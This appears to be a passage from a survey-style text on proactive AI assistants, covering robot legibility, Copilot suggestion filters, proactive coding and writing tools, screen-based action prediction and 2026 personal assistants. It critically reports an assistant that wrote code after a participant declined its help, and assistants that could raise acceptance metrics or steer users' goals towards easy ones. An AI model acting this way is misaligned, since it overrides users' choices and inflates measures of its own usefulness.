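To adjust to the robot, the user needs to know what it is about to do. *Legible* motion is movement that helps an observer work out the robot's goal quickly. Dragan describes a robot arm reaching for the one on the right of two bottles. The direct paths to the two bottles look much the same at first, so the arm swings further to the right than it needs to, and people identify its goal sooner.

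The same idea applies to the order of steps in a task. A robot can choose a slightly less efficient first step if that leaves only one sensible way to continue. People found it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way.

An assistant that is guessing the user's goal can use legible motion to show her the guess. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, consider someone steering an arm towards a tissue with a cup close by. If the arm helps by taking the shortest path, she can't tell which object it thinks she wants, so she keeps steering even when it has guessed correctly. Their robot scores each possible movement a by

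log π(a | s, g*) − log π(a | s, g′)

where g* is the goal it thinks most likely and g′ is the other goal that a would suit best. If users who want the tissue would make a movement with probability 0.30 and users who want the cup with probability 0.28, the score is only 0.07. A small detour with probabilities 0.20 and 0.05 scores 1.39. The robot adds this score, times a weight, to a measure of how close the movement brings it to g*.

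In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects, and halfway through, the program paused to ask what they thought the robot was doing. With ordinary assistance, they named the robot's goal correctly in 54% of trials, hardly better than chance. With a moderate weight on legibility, they were right in 96%. A higher weight raised this to 99%, but people didn't rate the collaboration any better, and some found the robot too assertive.

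Fifteen other people then used a real robot arm. Legible motion reduced their control effort by 27%, apparently because they stopped steering once they could see that the robot had identified their goal. The detours lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The reduced effort is probably worth the extra time for someone who finds a joystick tiring.

Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, but judging by their formula for sharing control, it could be unpleasant. When the robot is certain and close to an object, its command gets 80% of the weight. If the user pushes the other way at full speed, the arm keeps moving towards the wrong object at 60% of full speed until her input lowers the robot's confidence, though she would see the mistake coming. The arm also takes over completely when she lets go of the joystick, whether she agrees with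 it or has given up.

### Steering the user

A legible robot shows the user what it is going to do and leaves her to respond. A planner that can predict her response can also choose actions that produce a desired response. The robot car described earlier does this with other drivers. Sadigh and colleagues published its planner in 2016, and Bansal and colleagues describe it as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a plan before the other responds.

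In related work, the car also provokes reactions to learn about the driver. Dragan explains that it may edge towards her lane because an attentive driver will brake and a distracted one won't. The planner maximizes the car's own reward plus

λ · (expected reduction in uncertainty about the driver)

Suppose the car estimates that the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that when nudged, attentive drivers brake 90% of the time and distracted ones 20%. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 11%. On average, the nudge removes about 0.4 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty. This reduction adds to the car's reward, but the driver's annoyance at being nudged affects the reward only if the designer has included it.

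There are good reasons to plan this way. Human drivers also edge forward to see who will let them in. A robot can't avoid influencing people who can see it, and if its planner ignores that influence, the effects will be unintended. Planned influence can also suit the person, as in the earlier example of handing over a mug. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that robots will increasingly have information their partners lack, and that a robot that always follows its partner can't use it. In one of their models, the robot may fail on purpose so that the person learns what the robot can't do.

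One problem is that an assistant can also influence people in order to predict them better. *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023) proposes rearranging a shared workspace and projecting virtual obstacles into it so that the person's movements are easier to interpret. The person then has to walk around obstacles that aren't there, and although better predictions presumably let the robot help her more, the predictions improve before the help does.

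This problem appears in the mathematics of adaptation as well. Let H(σ) stand for the goals the user adopts when the robot follows policy σ, and let σ_off be the best policy for her recorded goals. Patel and Chernova prove that

max over σ of V(σ, H(σ)) ≥ V(σ_off, H(σ_off))

A robot that plans for how her goals will change does at least as well as one that plans for her old goals, because it could always choose the latter's policy, σ_off. If V measures what she values, planning for the change is harmless, since she makes the omelette because she would rather have it. But a real robot has to estimate V from her behaviour, which its own actions have shaped. It could then get a high score by leading her towards goals that are easy to serve.

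GAP's estimate of what users accept can mistake giving up for approval. The estimate goes up when the user builds on a placement and down when she reverses it. If she moves her mug back from the desk every day for a month and then stops bothering, she will look like someone who has come to like it on the desk. The robot's accuracy and F1 score will rise even though she still wants the mug elsewhere.

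A few attempts in a laboratory can't show how often this would happen, and Patel and Chernova say researchers will need to study it with real users over long periods. In the meantime, a robot could ask her, or leave the mug alone on some mornings and see where she puts it.

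## Software assistants that act before they are asked

A household robot can learn from acceptance and rejection by tracking which objects its user puts back. Code editors have collected the same kind of evidence from far more people. When a programmer using GitHub Copilot pauses, the program displays a prediction of the next piece of code in grey at the cursor. She can accept it by pressing a key or reject it by continuing to type. Rejecting a wrong suggestion leaves her file unchanged, but reading it may take her a few seconds.

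### When should an editor show a suggestion?

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a suggestion is worth those seconds. Let W be the time the programmer needs to write the code herself, V the time to check a suggestion, E the time to edit it after accepting it, and τ the time she spends waiting for it to appear. If she accepts with probability p, and a rejected suggestion leaves W unchanged, showing it takes an average of

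V + τ + p · E + (1 − p) · W

compared with W if the editor shows nothing. The suggestion therefore saves time when

p > (V + τ) / (W − E)

Suppose the code takes 30 seconds to write and 10 to edit, and she spends 4 seconds checking the suggestion and 1 waiting for it. The threshold is then 5/20, or 0.25. This is the earlier threshold rule, with checking and waiting as the time lost to a wrong guess.

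An editor can't measure most of these times. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. Their filter therefore uses only the probability that the programmer will accept a suggestion, and hides suggestions whose probability is below a cut-off. Before Copilot generates a suggestion, a first model checks the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If she has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, there is little point in generating another. When this model's prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model determines whether to show it.

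The data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions from 2022-era Copilot over two weeks and accepted roughly one in five. In sessions held back for testing, the filter could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Hiding suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time, because programmers rejected that share overall. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. It would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted, compared with 6% at the gentler setting.

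Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing when it appears, which the editor mostly can't detect. In a smaller set of recordings, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. With these labels, a model correctly predicted whether they accepted a suggestion 83.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% without them.

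GitHub has since built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot and found that filters of this type raise the acceptance rate. But Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter only on past sessions, and they say a user study is needed to find out whether it makes programmers more productive.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of help

Hiding suggestions that programmers are likely to reject raises the acceptance rate even if nobody works any faster. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the aggressive setting would raise the rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this figure to be too high. Subtracting the hidden suggestions that programmers would have accepted gives about 38%. In either case, the programmer accepts fewer suggestions in total than before. She saves the time she would have spent reading the hidden suggestions, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure this.

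An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by making shorter suggestions. Suppose it can write a five-line function, and each line has a 90% chance of being right if the lines before it are. The whole function has a 59% chance of being right, while the first line alone has a 90% chance. Offering one line at a time therefore raises the acceptance rate, but the programmer has to read and accept five suggestions to get the same function.

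Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to score partial solutions to 164 programming problems. Every partial solution was correct as far as it went, so the complete answer was usually the most useful suggestion. But when the model was given at least one line of the solution, its highest-scoring suggestion for more than 60 problems covered no more than a fifth of the full answer. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or symbol). The bias may come partly from Copilot itself, since the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown.

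Acceptance is an imperfect measure of whether a suggestion helped, because someone can get an idea from a suggestion they reject or spend ten minutes correcting one they accept. It is even less reliable when an assistant does more than complete code. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, say that the field has no agreed measures for whether an agent's unrequested work is useful or just activity. They propose judging an agent by how it decides what matters next and whether to show the developer a finding, what evidence it has, and how it changes after feedback. Their measures are still a proposal, so studies of programmers at work are a better guide for now.

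### Coding help that nobody requested

Code completion works at the cursor, but a chat assistant that can read the whole file can point out a bug elsewhere. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built one with GPT-4o in *Need Help?*. If the programmer stops typing for five seconds, it offers up to three suggestions, each with a one-line summary that she can open. It then waits at least 20 seconds before offering more. If she starts typing while it is generating suggestions, it doesn't show them. When her program fails with an error, it offers help immediately.

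Sixty-five students spent 20 minutes on programming tasks with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions of this proactive assistant. One version could also preview its changes in the student's code. Another, more persistent version made five suggestions at a time and waited 5 seconds between sets instead of 20.

| Version | Gain in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
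|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains were significant. The persistent version helped students about as much as the version with previews did, but fewer than half of the students wanted it, and many called it distracting or annoying.

Offering help unprompted probably accounts for only part of the gains. The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code, so students had to copy in whatever it needed, and one called it "pretty useless" for this reason. An assistant that could read the code but waited for a question might have produced much of the benefit, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

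Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found no overall gain in speed. Eighteen people each completed three programming tasks with different versions of a GPT-4-based assistant. One version responded only to prompts and to comments in the code. Another started conversations and edited the code unprompted, without showing where it was working. The third also acted unprompted, but it had a visible cursor and could attach a conversation to a particular piece of code.

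| Version | Seconds to take in each response | Perceived disruption, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the user | 34.5 | 1.6 |
| Acts unprompted | 19.8 | 4.6 |
| Acts unprompted, with a visible cursor | 18.7 | 3.8 |

Participants understood the unprompted messages faster, perhaps because these concerned what they were already working on. But task times, which averaged 16 minutes and 46 seconds, didn't differ significantly between versions. The visible cursor seemed to help people follow what the assistant was doing, although the last two versions didn't differ significantly in how disruptive they were.

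The two unprompted versions stepped in 398 times. Participants used 53% of these interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They most welcomed help after changing several lines or running the program. Pauses were a bad cue, because people who stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem themselves first. This suggests a problem with Chen and colleagues' assistant, which treats a five-second pause as a chance to step in.

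Half the participants also came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they watched and reviewed it. One said they were paying less attention to the code and more to finding the words that would make the assistant solve the problem. Others worried that they no longer understood the program well enough to maintain it. Four felt they kept overall control. The exercise lasted only half an hour and nobody had to return to the code later, so it can't show how much this loss of understanding would matter.

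### Five days of ordinary work

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of unprompted suggestions about code quality. The researchers added the suggestions to Fleet, an editor made by JetBrains, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their own projects.

The assistant could step in at three moments, and the timing made a large difference. Developers opened 52% of its offers after a *commit*, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. They opened 46% when the assistant had judged one of their requests ambiguous. Right after declining an AI edit, they opened only 31% of its follow-up offers and actively dismissed 62%. One developer said that these felt like advertising. Developers who decline an edit apparently seldom want to discuss it with the assistant, even though declining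 suggests that they still need something.

The rates stayed fairly steady over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. People who disliked the offers may have stopped first, which would have helped keep the rates up.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code in conversations the assistant started, and 101 seconds in conversations they started themselves (p = 0.0016). Pu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, so the result is probably not due to chance. It is less clear that the difference represents saved time, because the measurement covers only code that developers accepted or copied, and people may ask for help with harder problems than the ones an assistant raises. They may also check unrequested suggestions less carefully.

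Two thirds of the developers said the feature helped them finish tasks faster, but Kuo and colleagues did not time the tasks. Only 27% considered the suggestions reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Newer models have overtaken the ones all these assistants used, so the suggestions should be better now, but they may still interrupt people who want to be left alone.

### Writing partners that ask questions

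Good moments to act are even harder to find in writing, where a pause may mean that the writer is stuck, concentrating or rereading. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a one-week study by Google DeepMind and Cornell University, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) had writers specify the moments themselves. They gave 16 employees of a large software company an editor for creating AI "partners".

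The writer gives each partner a role, such as finding evidence. She chooses which events trigger it, such as a pause, the end of a sentence or the selection of some text. She also describes when its help would be relevant, for example when a claim has no example to support it. After one of these events, a small language model reads the text, the writer's goal for the session and her last 15 seconds of keystrokes, and picks at most two partners whose conditions fit.

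A picked partner appears only as a small tag beside the text. The tag fades after 15 seconds if the writer ignores it. If she clicks it, she sees a question. For a piece about the training habits of tennis players, the question might be how an anecdote about Rafael Nadal's drills could illustrate the point. The partner inserts text only if she clicks another button, and she can then keep or undo the change. The editor thus separates suggesting from executing, and the writer decides each time whether to have a suggestion carried out.

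Across 66 writing sessions, participants often ignored the tags to keep their flow. When they opened one, they used the question to find ideas or check their work. They found small tags and open questions less intrusive than instructions. Satisfaction averaged 8.2 out of 10 and rose by about a third of a point with each session (p = 0.036).

Zhang and colleagues designed the study to explore how people would use such partners, not to test whether the partners work. No one wrote without the partners for comparison, and all the participants already used AI for writing at least once a week. The ratings therefore show that a group of willing users liked this design over a week, but not whether it helped them write better or faster.

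### Predicting the next action from the screen

An editor can record only what happens inside it. An assistant meant to help with everything a person does on a phone or computer needs a much broader user model. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to learn such a model from a record of the screen.

The data are 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 adults, covering about 1,800 hours of use. An earlier research project recorded them over four weeks in March and April 2021. A model that can read images turned them into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. The task is to read the last 16 actions and predict the next eight, or roughly the next two minutes.

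The predictor, LongNAP, is adapted from an open model with seven billion parameters. It first writes a short note about what the user seems to be doing, then uses it to search its memory of earlier notes about her. If she has just received critical reviews of a research paper, the search may turn up notes recording that she tends to put off writing and likes to divide work among her co-authors on Slack. LongNAP then revises its reasoning and predicts that she will check her experiments and message her co-authors.

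Training LongNAP requires no labels from the user, because the system can observe what she does next. Another language model scores each prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what she did. Training makes LongNAP more likely to produce the reasoning and searches that led to high scores. LongNAP also saves its best notes to memory.

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash given examples from the user's past, and 0.21 for the same open model trained only to imitate the recorded actions. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the test score, so LongNAP could have learned to make predictions that this particular judge scores highly. Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions by hand, and they also preferred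 LongNAP's most of the time.

A score of 0.5 roughly means that the prediction gets the main actions right but differs in details or order. LongNAP reached this score in 17.1% of cases overall, and in 25.9% when counting only the tenth of cases where it was most confident. This is impressive given how many things a person might do next on a phone, but it is still a weak basis for acting. Under the threshold rule, a prediction that is right 25.9% of the time justifies an action only if the harm from a mistake is less than about a third of the benefit from a success (0.259/0.741 = 0.35). Loading an app in the background might meet that condition, but sending a message would not.

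People also differed in how predictable they were. One of the highest scores, 0.46, was for someone who used the phone almost entirely for online surveys. When Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, the average fell to about 0.26, so a good predictor seems to need a lot of data about the individual user. The test was also offline, with people whose phones had no such assistant, so it didn't measure how they would respond to one.

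A full record of the screen is a serious privacy risk because it includes banking, private messages and health information. It also includes messages from people who may not have agreed to any recording. Shaikh and colleagues kept the data on secure servers and sent screenshots to Google's models only through a channel that their university had approved for health data. They acknowledge that individual users would find such precautions very hard to arrange. They suggest running the predictor on the user's own device, or having a small local model remove private details before any data leaves the device. They also warn that people are likely to disclose more when recording is easy and the assistant is useful.

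Shaikh and colleagues released a simple demonstration called SleepWalk, which passes LongNAP's predictions to a computer-use agent that carries out the predicted actions. They point out that a correct prediction may still be unhelpful, since someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate.

### The personal assistants of 2026

Companies have moved faster than the research. In May 2026, NDTV reported an interview in which Catherine Wu, who leads product development for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, called "proactivity" the next major step. Describing where the company wanted to go, she said she expected Claude to learn what people work on and set up automations for them.

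By late October, several companies had launched or announced personal assistants of this kind. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) describes early experience with two of them, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and mentions that Anthropic was moving quickly to respond with Claude Duet. Siegler, an investor who writes a technology blog, says the new assistants monitor a user's email, calendar and to-do list, decide what to remind her about, and sometimes propose actions they could take for her. Muse also has a feed that suggests ways to use it.

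In one of his modest, practical examples, an assistant reminded him to answer a message by the deadline stated in it. In another, an assistant found emails related to a question in a conversation, which would have taken him many minutes to find himself. He considers unprompted messages essential because people who can ask for anything often don't know what to ask for. He also thinks people will turn off an assistant that sends too many messages or seems to know too much.

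Siegler suggests that even five minutes saved per task adds up. That may be true, but he didn't time the tasks or count the useless messages. If a useful reminder saves five minutes and a useless one wastes 30 seconds, the assistant saves time overall when more than one reminder in eleven is useful. This low threshold could explain why an assistant with mediocre predictions still pleases an enthusiast. The calculation changes if the reminders interrupt difficult work, or if the assistant starts to act by itself.

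Siegler notes that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch. Downloads are evidence that people are curious about the product, but little evidence of whether it saves them time. Neither his account nor Wu's interview compares people who have such an assistant with people who don't, or with people whose assistant does the same work only on request. The case for the benefits of these products is therefore based on impressions and company plans, which are weaker evidence than even the small coding studies.

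### A correct prediction is not permission

These assistants can often draft an email as easily as they can send it. Suppose an assistant has drafted 200 replies for a user, who sent 190 unchanged and corrected the other ten. The assistant can reasonably predict, with a probability of 0.95, that the user will send the next draft unchanged.

That figure describes drafts she read first. If the assistant starts sending replies without showing them to her, about ten wrong ones in every 200 will reach other people, because she will no longer be checking them. As in the model by Tang and colleagues, her approval of past drafts doesn't authorise the assistant to send new ones.

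Even when the assistant writes exactly the email the user would have written, she might have waited until the next day to send it, or phoned instead. The recipient will also take a sent email as her word, and she will have to answer for it. If the assistant leaves the email as a draft, she can still decide whether and when to send it.

A prediction based on a user's habits can also be correct about behaviour she is trying to change. If she wants to stop answering her manager's emails at midnight, an assistant that answers them for her at that hour has predicted her behaviour correctly but made the habit harder to break. To avoid this, the assistant would need to know what she wants to do, which her past behaviour doesn't always reveal.

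In the study by Pu and colleagues, the assistant asked one participant which of them should write an import statement, a line that makes code from elsewhere available to the program. The participant offered to write it, but the assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line itself. The assistant may have been right that the program needed the line, but the participant had just explicitly refused its help. This mistake takes a second to undo in a code editor, but it would be harder to undo if the assistant had sent an email.

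An assistant can let each person approve certain actions in advance instead of confirming every step. A user might allow it to decline any meeting on a Friday afternoon but require it to show her every message to a client. This accommodates people with different preferences. While Kuo and colleagues were developing their assistant, one developer said they would expect to confirm before it even sent a new request to the chat, but a participant in the later field study wanted it to open the chat without asking. Siegler reports that many early adopters already let their agents do some tasks automatically.

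The assistant still has to predict well within the limits the user sets. If it mistakes a job interview for a routine meeting and declines it, that is a bad decision even though she gave it general permission. It should ask when it is unsure, even about actions she has allowed.

Drafting needs permission too, because the assistant has to read her mail to do it. She may be happy for it to read work emails but not messages from her doctor. Siegler thinks this kind of trust is a major obstacle for the new assistants. He was surprised that Google didn't launch one first, since it probably already holds many people's email and calendars, and those users wouldn't have to connect their accounts. But someone who lets a company store her email has not agreed to let an assistant study it for habits or write to people in her name.
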